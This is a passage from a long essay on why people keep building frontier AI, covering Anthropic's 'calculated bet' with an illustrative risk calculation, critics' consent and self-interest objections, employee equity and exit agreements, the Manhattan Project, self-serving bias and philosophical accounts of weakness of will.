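*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, describes the company's position as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

Amodei calls his plan for influencing those others a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, attracts talented staff through responsible practices that rivals then have to match, and shares analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. He stresses that this is different from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody builds unsafe AI. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other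 companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and a company can take an interest in a safety practice without adopting it.

Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought much more computing power than it had planned. The company believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

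Altman puts more emphasis on sharing the technology. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction*, he compares the struggle to control AGI to a "ring of power" and thinks the only solution is for nobody to have the ring. He wants OpenAI to have a voice but not all the power. This differs from Anthropic's bet because wide access may prevent one company from dominating but also make misuse harder to stop.

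### What the careful company has to achieve

The bet can fail even if the company is more careful than its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out. If it enters, it has a 40% chance of becoming the leader, in which case the risk is 12%. In the other 60% of cases, somebody else leads.

If the company's presence doesn't change the risk under other leaders, the overall risk is:

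0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 20% = 16.8%

The company has then reduced the risk by 3.2 percentage points. But its presence might also make the others hurry. If the risk under other leaders becomes r, the overall risk is 4.8% + 0.6r, which equals the original 20% when r is about 25.3%. The case for entering therefore fails if the company raises the risk under other leaders by more than about 5.3 points.

| Risk if another company leads | Overall risk with the careful company |
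|---|---|
| 17% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 16.8% |
| 25.3% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 22.8% |

The top row shows a successful Race to the Top, in which the careful company makes its rivals safer too. The bottom row shows a company that makes the world more dangerous despite being much safer than its rivals.

The limit of 5.3 points depends on the company's chance of leading. If that chance is 20%, the company's entry does harm once it raises the risk under other leaders by more than 2 points. If it is 60%, the limit is 12 points.

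The example also assumes that somebody will certainly build the dangerous technology. Suppose instead that this is certain if the careful company enters, but that there is only an 84% chance of others building it if the company stays out. The risk without the company is then 0.84 × 20% = 16.8%, the same as with it. Entering therefore reduces the risk only if the chance that others would build it anyway is above 84%. This comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, but it shows how much the bet depends on the claim that the technology is inevitable.

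### Whether a careful entrant speeds up the race

Amodei acknowledges this tension in his plan. A company that is ahead can do more to pull its rivals towards better practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. The quantities in the example are therefore linked. A company that tries to raise its chance of leading from 40% to 60% gains a more generous limit, but the models it releases along the way may make its rivals hurry.

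Critics accuse Anthropic of advancing AI capabilities more than it had promised. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, summarises the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier.

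Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. He also thinks people underestimate how strongly Anthropic's example affects other companies. If he is right, Anthropic could belong in the top row of the table.

The simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the opposite effect could be large. With ability and enmity both set to 1, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster by a third, from 50% to about 67%. In the invented example, taking part is better only if the chance rises by less than about a quarter, from 20% to 25.3%. But every team in that model is equally careful, so it leaves out the advantage that Anthropic claims. Estimating the effect of a real company would require knowing what its rivals would have done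 without it.

### Every company can call itself the careful one

Anyone who distrusts the existing developers can make the careful-company argument. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Fortune lists the sale as an event that inspired Elon Musk and Altman to join forces and found OpenAI. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that Amodei then left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative. Clune's company has since joined the field with its own commitment to safety. Each founder may have been sincere, but more companies are now competing to build the technology they were worried about.

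Founders could also easily overestimate their own caution. If the risk when the company in the example leads is 18%, not the 12% it assumed, its entry does harm once it adds more than about 1.3 percentage points to the risk under other leaders. Several companies could each calculate that their own entry helps and together make everyone less safe.

A defender can answer that one developer may really test its models more thoroughly than another, and that it would be strange to tell the most careful company to leave because careless ones make the same claims about themselves. This is a fair reply, but it means that a company's description of its own values is weak evidence of how careful it is, so outsiders need to be able to compare what the companies do.

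### The people nobody asked

Even if a careful company reduces the overall risk, the people exposed to the remaining risk never agreed to it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that "No one voted for this" and argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build AGI at all. Anthropic and a non-profit organisation once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help update the principles for Claude. Obsolete dismisses this as little more than "market research", because the company decides what to do with the answers and doesn't ask whether the technology should exist.

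Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and he told CBS that a combination of democratically elected governments might eventually oversee it, though he expected this to take years. But these statements are about using and governing AI, so they don't answer the objection that the decision to build it came before the public had a say.

One reply is that abstaining would not have given the public a vote either. If a less careful company had taken Anthropic's place, the same people would have faced a greater risk, still without being asked. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a cure. Elected governments could also restrict AI development. But a government's failure to forbid something is weak evidence that its citizens consent, and people in other countries can't vote for that government.

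The strength of the objection depends partly on the break-even calculation. People rarely demand that a rescuer ask permission before making them safer, but it is uncertain whether a new AI company does make them safer, and the company makes that estimate itself while standing to profit from the answer. Anthropic concedes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It says it takes full responsibility for its actions in the world as it is, but taking responsibility does not give it the permission of the people affected.

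### When the argument suits the person making it

Karpf's September 2026 criticism is unusual in granting that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Karpf thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He also argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing down all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He concludes that governments should not let the industry design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions are.

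The American Conservative also accepts that Amodei may have some good intentions, but warns that the rules he wants could shut out smaller competitors. Both critics suspect the same self-interest, but Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules more aggressively.

Anthropic argues that commercial success serves its mission by paying for research on frontier models and giving the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This may be true, but it makes the company's motives hard to test, because almost any profitable decision could count as serving the mission.

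Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models, which presumably lost it sales. But it announced the pause after listing its shares, so the decision doesn't show whether it would have put safety ahead of the listing.

Google DeepMind's history shows how a safeguard can weaken once a company depends on somebody else's resources. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he obtained a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. About ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces. When Perrigo asked whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI, Hassabis said he had not, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and the technology more widely available. Those reasons are relevant, but they also allowed Google to do what it wanted.

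The belief that taking part is better than abstaining may serve the builders' interests, but that does not prove that they are insincere or wrong. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only if the company specifies in advance what evidence would convince it to stop.

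## The view that money, status and curiosity keep people in the work

Someone building AI who believes that taking part does more good than staying out may be right, but they would also lose a great deal by changing their mind. Frontier developers offer their staff money, the respect of their peers and some of the most interesting problems in science. These rewards can keep employees in the job even when they think it's wrong to stay, or can weaken their worry until staying no longer seems wrong.

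### How frontier developers pay their staff

Employees of a frontier developer usually receive equity, a stake in the company, on top of a salary. Some of it comes as options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and some as restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Both vest over time, so an employee who resigns loses whatever hasn't vested. Support staff can get equity too. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity that it described as a major part of the pay, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

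OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts this at about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they went public. Stock pay equalled 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. Some of OpenAI's researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

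Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees depend on sales the company arranges. People Matters reports that OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. Early in 2026, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least a year's service sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

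A stock market listing lets employees sell their shares to anyone. When Anthropic listed at $83 a share in November, its 5,300 employees held equity worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The average is misleading because early employees hold far more than recent ones and some of the equity may belong to people who have left. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports that someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million worth once it vests.

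Nobody outside the company knows how many employees are rich. Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 5,100 hold more than $1 million in equity and about 600 hold more than $100 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million. The estimates may differ partly because Sacra counted only vested equity. IBTimes Australia points out that both come from models.

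Much of this wealth still depends on staying. At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $46 billion had not vested. Employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. After that, many must schedule their sales in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026). Even fully vested employees may therefore have most of their money tied to the company's share price.

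### What it costs to leave or speak out

Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest in equal parts over four years. The table uses these invented figures to show what she would lose by resigning at different times.

| When she leaves | Unvested shares if the price hasn't changed | Unvested shares if the price has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $3 million | $30 million |
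| After 2 years | $2 million | $20 million |
| After 3 years | $1 million | $10 million |
| After 4 years | Nothing | Nothing |

If the share price has risen tenfold after two years, she will receive shares now worth $20 million by staying for the other two. If she left for a university job with a salary $300,000 a year lower, she would lose only $600,000 in salary over the same period, so nearly all of the cost of leaving comes from the shares. Investors made leaving this expensive by bidding up the share price, without the company having to raise her pay.

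Speaking out costs an employee less than resigning, but the expected loss can still be large. If she would lose $20 million by being dismissed, and thinks that criticising the company in public carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $2 million. Even if she expects no punishment, she may keep quiet for fear that bad publicity would lower the value of her shares.

The table also shows why a worried employee might delay leaving. Each additional year brings another quarter of the shares and reduces the amount the employee would forfeit by leaving. That amount reaches zero only if the company grants no more shares, and a company that wants to keep someone can grant more.

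Companies often make new employees wait before any equity vests. OpenAI cut this wait from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). One of its executives told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks. It also lets an employee who becomes alarmed after three months leave with some equity.

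IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, said very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving. That fits the view that money keeps people in the work, but turnover would also be low if employees believed in the company's mission.

Large fortunes can eventually make it easier for people to leave. Writing about OpenAI's stock pay in 2024, Sherwood News asked why employees who were already rich, and whom any competitor would hire, would stay at a company that had changed its mission. An engineer's second $20 million would probably change her life less than her first. Equity should therefore do most to keep people in their jobs while most of it is unvested, and less once they have enough money to do whatever they like.

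### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

The engineer in the example can keep her vested shares if she leaves. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement the company gave them. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to disclose that the agreement existed.

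The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to handle advanced AI responsibly, and he estimated that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Under the same threat, the engineer in the example would have another $20 million at risk after two years, and she could lose it for something she said long after leaving.

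Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. It later said former employees could take part in its share sales on the same terms as current ones, which mattered because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who cannot sell them.

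Since January 2026, a California statute has also protected certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The dispute removed a penalty for speaking after leaving, but neither OpenAI's new policy nor the statute affects unvested shares. Employees still lose these when they resign, and the loss has grown with the companies' valuations.

### Standing, careers and curiosity

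Scientists have stayed on dangerous projects for much less money. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, so he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, he asks why the many colleagues who had shared his main reason for joining stayed.

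The motive they gave him most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

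Only the last group clearly acted against their own judgement. The second had found a new reason to think the work was right, and the first had put off judging it. Rotblat adds that these groups were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide how to use their work. The physicist Hans Bethe gave a similar impression at a 1954 government hearing, when he said that only after the bombing of Japan "did we start thinking about the moral implications" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

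Rotblat could not discuss the matter with colleagues after announcing that he was leaving, so he relied on earlier and later conversations. He published his account about forty years afterwards. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than that account, though no less noble. Rotblat's list is therefore better evidence of what kinds of motive people had than of how common each was.

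Rotblat's story also shows how an institution can make leaving harder without paying anyone to stay. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where he worked, produced a file that accused him of spying. The chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, which meant his colleagues could not learn from his example.

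Later, when he wanted to leave nuclear physics for a medical college, his mentor James Chadwick warned him that he would never become a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, if he did. The society elected him at the age of 86, after another physicist had taken up his case.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made the best-known statement about curiosity at the 1954 hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. He said that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about its use only after they have succeeded. He was answering questions about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb, although people often quote the remark as his explanation of the atomic bomb. He did say that it had been that way with the atomic bomb too. In 1949 a committee he chaired had advised against a crash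 programme to build the hydrogen bomb. By early 1951 physicists had found a much more promising design, and Oppenheimer said he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known about that design.

In the same answer, he said that the world would be somewhat safer if both sides had been able to avoid developing such weapons. He apparently regretted the result but still found the design hard to oppose. But he was defending himself against suspicions of disloyalty, which gave him a reason to present his earlier opposition as technical. Polenberg also records him saying that he would have done anything he was asked if he had thought it technically feasible.

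AI researchers have similar temptations. Christopher Kirchhoff, a former Pentagon official who spent three months at Anthropic in 2024, told Weinberg about an early demonstration in which an AI system bought a sweatshirt online without human help. "Everyone knew it was a door to the future," he said. Anyone who resigned would have lost early access to such systems as well as their shares. Curiosity may also be harder to satisfy than a wish for money, because each new model leaves researchers with questions that only the next one can answer.

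### How a reward can change a belief

Rotblat's third group knew they were protecting their careers. People can also come to believe what suits them without realising it. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments on this self-serving bias, including several of their own.

One of the simplest studies asked people what a worker should fairly be paid for ten hours if another had been paid $25 for seven. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker said $30.29. Both answers can be defended, since one can argue for paying people by the hour or for paying them more equally, but people tended to prefer the principle that favoured them.

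Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues then gave pairs of participants the same evidence from a real court case, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal costs if they took too long.

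In one experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and others learned them afterwards. In another, the researchers asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| Condition | Average gap between the two sides' guesses | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Learned their roles before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
| Learned their roles after reading | $6,936 | 6% |
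| No list of weaknesses | $21,783 | 35% |
| Listed weaknesses in their own case | $4,674 | 4% |

The first two rows suggest that the bias arises largely while people interpret the evidence. If participants had just been exaggerating to get a better deal, the timing of learning their roles should have mattered less. They also had no reason to exaggerate their guesses, which were private and could earn them a bonus. Telling participants about the bias did not remove it, apparently because they expected it to affect the other side.

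These experiments were small, with fewer than 50 pairs in each condition, and concerned court awards with a few dollars at stake. They did not test whether $40 million in shares changes an engineer's estimate of extinction risk. But Babcock and Loewenstein also found signs of the bias among professionals. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania chose comparable districts for pay negotiations, the unions picked districts with somewhat higher salaries than those the boards picked.

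Financial interest does not seem simply to make people deny the danger of AI. If it did, the employees with the most equity should be the least worried, but Marks observes that concern rises with seniority. Hubinger's high estimate of the risk is also hard to explain as wishful thinking.

But Anthropic employees can admit that AI is dangerous without having to leave. They would have a much stronger reason to leave if they concluded that the company made the danger worse, or that a rival would not have built the same models as soon. The careful-company argument depends on rejecting both conclusions, and the evidence is open to interpretation, as it was in the court case. Self-serving bias is therefore more likely to affect what employees believe about their own company than what they believe about AI.

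Like the participants who read the evidence first, many of Anthropic's early employees were worried about AI before they had anything to gain from the company, which had only about $41 million in sales in 2023. But they have had to judge Anthropic's later decisions, such as releasing frontier models, while holding its shares.

### What investors and bills require of managers

A manager with no personal interest in money would still have to pay the company's bills. Suppose a developer expects $60 billion in revenue next year and has promised to spend $50 billion on computing power and staff. If delaying a model cuts that revenue by 20%, a $10 billion surplus becomes a $2 billion loss, because the company owes the $50 billion whether or not it releases anything. The more it has committed in advance, the shorter the delay it can afford. Anthropic's commitments include more than $100 billion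 for Amazon's cloud services, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment.

A company that is losing money can cover its losses by raising more from investors, but it has to convince them that it will grow. CTech reports that OpenAI's stock pay adds to a fast-growing operating loss and dilutes its shareholders. A falling share price would also make that pay less attractive, so managers who want to keep their researchers have to care about the price even if they don't care about the shareholders.

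Investors watch whether a company is ahead. When Anthropic filed to go public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) listed the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI first, and warned that it might not last because Google was raising $80 billion for AI. A manager who slows down for safety has to explain to shareholders why the lead is shrinking. Nolan reports that Marks named commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons companies keep building.

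Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it has a legal duty to balance its mission against shareholders' returns, and trustees with no financial interest in the company ultimately choose a majority of its board. Investors consider these arrangements when valuing the company. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8 but thought it could end up between 5.5 and 8.5. The arrangements allow the board to put safety before profit, but the company would still have to pay for its computing power during a pause.

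In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Investors pressed for his return, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The employees had been about to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many of them also trusted Altman or thought the board had handled the matter badly, so it is hard to say how much the money influenced them.

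### People who act against their financial interest

Some people have been willing to lose a lot of money. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement when he thought it would cost him most of his wealth, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. These cases show that money doesn't keep everyone in the work, but they provide little evidence about the many who stayed.

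Altman has no equity in OpenAI and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune, so his pay can't explain why he keeps building AI. Influence and a place in history might explain it, but so might the moral obligation he describes, and his pay doesn't help us tell which.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Fore puts their stakes at about $19.9 billion each, so each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge is evidence that personal luxury is not their main aim. They still have an interest in Anthropic's success, though, because a higher share price also means more money for causes they care about.

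Anthropic offers its staff a similar incentive. Mint reports that employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that the company adds three shares for each one they pledge. If an employee pledges shares worth $10 million, charities could receive $40 million. An employee who thinks this money will save lives may find it harder to call for a pause than one who only wants money for themselves.

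Well-paid employees have also campaigned for a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Some of Anthropic's early employees, who had the most to gain from its listing, signed a petition that month urging the US government to lead such an effort. One of them, Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models, wrote that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

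The campaign shows that these people still have concerns and will voice them despite holding equity. But they give up much less by signing than they would by resigning. A slowdown that applied to every company might lower the value of their shares, but it would not let a rival overtake their company, and they would keep their jobs and unvested equity.

### How to tell reward from conviction

Both explanations predict that most employees will stay, so a better test is whether behaviour changes when the reward changes and the danger does not. If unvested equity keeps worried people in their jobs, departures should rise after large vesting dates and share sales. A wave of resignations from Anthropic once staff can sell more stock, after the 2026 earnings report, would be some evidence for this, but some people retire when they become rich, whatever they think of AI. It would be more informative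 to compare resignation rates among employees who had previously called for a slowdown and similarly wealthy colleagues who had not.

OpenAI's abolition of its vesting wait in December 2025 allows another comparison. If the wait had been keeping alarmed new employees in their jobs, more of them should have left within six months of joining after it ended than before.

Benson says that joining Anthropic early did more for an employee's wealth than being senior, so two engineers with the same job may hold very different amounts of equity. Researchers could ask both engineers how dangerous AI is, whether Anthropic makes the world safer and what would persuade them to leave. If the richer engineer had a much better opinion of the company, self-serving bias might explain the difference. But people who joined early may already have believed in the company more strongly, so the researchers would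 also need to know what both engineers thought before they were hired.

Employees' motives are unclear even when they keep their shares. In the sale at the $350 billion valuation, Anthropic's employees sold less than the $6 billion of stock investors wanted because they preferred to hold it until the listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources*. They may have believed in the company's mission, or simply expected the price to rise.

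## The view that judging something wrong does not by itself move people to stop

Some of the scientists Rotblat questioned at Los Alamos agreed that the bomb project should have stopped, but stayed for the sake of their careers. Their motive is clear, but it is harder to explain how people can do something they think is wrong when they are free not to. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about whether this ever happens, and psychologists have tried to measure how closely people's behaviour follows their moral views.

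### Socrates' denial and Aristotle's reply

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course of action is possible "will ever continue on his present course" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, 2008).

People who do what they know is worse usually explain it by saying that pleasure overcame them. Socrates gets his listeners to accept that the good and the pleasant are the same thing. The explanation then becomes that they chose the worse option because something good overcame them, which he considers absurd. He concludes that they misjudged how large the pleasures were. A nearby pleasure looks larger than a distant one, just as a nearby object does, so they believed they were choosing the better option.

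If Socrates is right, an engineer who says she ought to leave a frontier developer but stays has misjudged what is at stake, and would leave as soon as she saw it correctly. But his argument works only if the good and the pleasant are the same. If they differ, she could see correctly that staying is worse and still stay because she finds it more pleasant.

Aristotle replies in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' claim plainly conflicts with what we observe. He distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A drunk man can recite a philosopher's verses without taking in their meaning, and someone overcome by appetite may say "I shouldn't be doing this" in much the same way.

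This fits people who are carried away by temptation, but not everyone who gives in to it. The philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert at a college dinner when there was one for each guest. He didn't lose control or snatch at the dish, and he wrote that people often give in "with calm and even with finesse".

Aristotle also separates weak-willed people, who regret what they do, from intemperate people, who pursue too much pleasure because they think they should and don't regret it. He compares weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks, and intemperance to a chronic illness such as consumption. The engineer doesn't clearly belong in either group, because she calmly stays for years while believing that she shouldn't.

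### Davidson's three principles

The modern debate largely starts from a 1970 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?". By his definition, a person is weak-willed in doing something if they do it intentionally, believe they could do something else instead, and judge that the alternative would be better, all things considered. He was certain that people act like this. The difficulty was that two other principles, both plausible, seem to rule it out:

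- **P1.** If a person wants to do A more than B and believes they are free to do either, they will intentionally do A if they intentionally do either one.
- **P2.** If a person judges that it would be better to do A than B, they want to do A more than B.
- **P3.** Weak-willed actions exist.

Suppose A is leaving the company and B is staying. The engineer judges that leaving would be better, so P2 implies that she wants to leave more than she wants to stay. P1 then implies that she will leave if she intentionally does either. But P3 allows her to stay. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* calls the three an apparently inconsistent triad, meaning that anyone who accepts two of them seems forced to reject the third.

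Davidson kept all three by distinguishing judgements made in light of particular reasons from judgements made without qualification. The engineer might think that leaving is better in light of the danger, and that staying is better in light of the pay. She can then weigh all her reasons and conclude that leaving is better in light of everything she has considered. But that is still a judgement of the first kind, and she has not yet concluded, without qualification, that leaving is better.

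The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to the fictional detective Hercule Poirot, who may think all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. P2 applies only to the unqualified judgement, so someone who never reaches it can act against the balance of their reasons without violating P1 or P2. Davidson still considered such a person irrational, because a rational person does what they judge best given all the available reasons.

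Most later philosophers think Davidson didn't fully solve the problem. Michael Bratman imagined a man called Sam, who is drinking late at night although he has to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam answers that he thinks it would be best to stop, but he is drinking anyway. Sam seems to be acting against an unqualified judgement, which Davidson's principles rule out.

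*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson merely rephrases the problem, and recommends giving up P2. Alfred Mele also thinks that how much people want something can fail to match how good they judge it to be, for example because a reward that is close at hand motivates them more than its value warrants. This seems the most natural way to describe the engineer, who may have no doubt that leaving is better but want the next model, or the next block of shares, more.

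Weak-willed people can also act more wisely than if they had followed their own judgement. Nomy Arpaly gives the example of Emily, who believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, although she is unhappy and has little talent for it. If she quits on impulse, she goes against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. An engineer who thinks she should resign could likewise be mistaken, perhaps because she underestimates how much her safety work helps. Outsiders who accuse AI developers of hypocrisy often confuse acting against one's judgement with acting wrongly.

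### Holton's broken resolutions

Richard Holton argued in 1999 that philosophers had misidentified weakness of will. He thought that when ordinary people call someone weak-willed, they usually mean that the person gave up too readily on a resolution, which is an intention formed to withstand a temptation the person expects to feel later.

Suppose that when the engineer takes the job, she resolves to resign if the company ever releases a model its own testers consider unsafe. She makes this resolution in advance because she expects to have friends and valuable shares there by then. Three years later the company releases such a model. She thinks it over and decides that the testers were too cautious and that she can do more good by staying.

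Someone who now believes that staying is best isn't acting against her judgement by staying, but Holton might still call her weak-willed. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) explains that, on Holton's account, temptation often shifts people's judgement when it shouldn't, and resolutions exist to block such shifts.

Not every broken resolution shows weakness of will. Someone who plans to run five miles and then breaks a leg has a good reason to stay at home. The engineer would also have a good reason if new tests had shown that the model was safe. To call her weak-willed, we have to decide whether her change of mind was reasonable, and that may be as controversial as the original question. Google's abandoned pledge on military uses of DeepMind's AI raises the same difficulty. Whether people see a sensible revision or a company that gave in will depend on whether they accept Hassabis's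 reasons for the change.

Alison McIntyre concludes from Holton's account that admitting you are acting against your judgement is usually more rational than talking yourself out of that judgement. If the engineer breaks her resolution but still thinks she ought to leave, she is at least honest with herself about her reasons. If she persuades herself that staying is right, she no longer acts against her judgement, but only because she has changed it to suit her behaviour.

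Holton later qualified his claim about what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, he and May report experiments suggesting that several factors affect whether people use the term, and that neither his earlier definition nor Mele's was quite right. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* draws on Aristotle to argue that acting against one's judgement is still the more basic failure. Both that failure and the one Holton described matter here, because people may stay in a job they condemn or stop condemning it when the time comes to leave.

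### Whether a moral judgement has to motivate

Davidson's P2 concerns which of two options a person wants more. Motivational internalists make a weaker claim, that people who sincerely think they ought to do something must have at least some motivation to do it, and externalists deny this.

R. M. Hare held an extreme form of internalism. He thought moral judgements exist to answer the question "What shall I do?", so someone who sincerely thinks they ought to do something will do it if they can. If the engineer stays, Hare has two explanations. She may be psychologically unable to leave, or she may say "I ought to leave" while meaning only that other people would say she ought to. Both things happen, but neither explains an engineer who calmly renews her contract and defends her condemnation of the work with her own arguments.

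Most internalists today make a weaker claim. They accept that other desires can outweigh moral motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Their view therefore allows for an engineer who stays, as long as she has some motivation to leave.

Michael Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motivation reliably follows their moral opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates this with a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic. If a friend convinced her that abortion is permissible, we would expect her to stop. Smith thinks internalists can explain this easily because they believe the new judgement itself brings a new motivation, at least if she is rational and strong-willed.

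Externalists have to add a desire to explain why people act on their moral judgements. The obvious candidate is a general desire to do whatever is right, but Smith objects that good people care directly about justice or the welfare of their family. He argues that someone who cared only about doing the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, would be making a fetish of morality.

Externalists such as Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that a person can both want to be moral and care about others directly. A desire to be moral may first lead someone to help a stranger, whom they then come to care about for their own sake. This reply seems sufficient. Smith's argument shows that moral opinions and motives usually change together, which externalists accept, but not that they must.

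David Brink defends externalism by appealing to the amoralist, a person who understands morality and sincerely judges some things wrong but doesn't care. If such a person is conceivable, moral judgement does not necessarily motivate. Internalists answer that amoralists either don't fully grasp moral concepts or use them to report what others think, as Hare described. Brink expects most people to have some moral motivation, because sympathy is a deep and widespread part of human psychology, but he regards this as a fact about people, not about the nature of moral judgement.

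Both sides also cite real cases. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression. Adina Roskies adds patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason about moral questions much as other people do, but they often fail to act on their conclusions and don't show the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged pictures. Her critics doubt that these patients make genuine moral judgements, or that they lack motivation altogether. The dispute is partly about what counts as a moral judgement, so more brain scans may not settle it.

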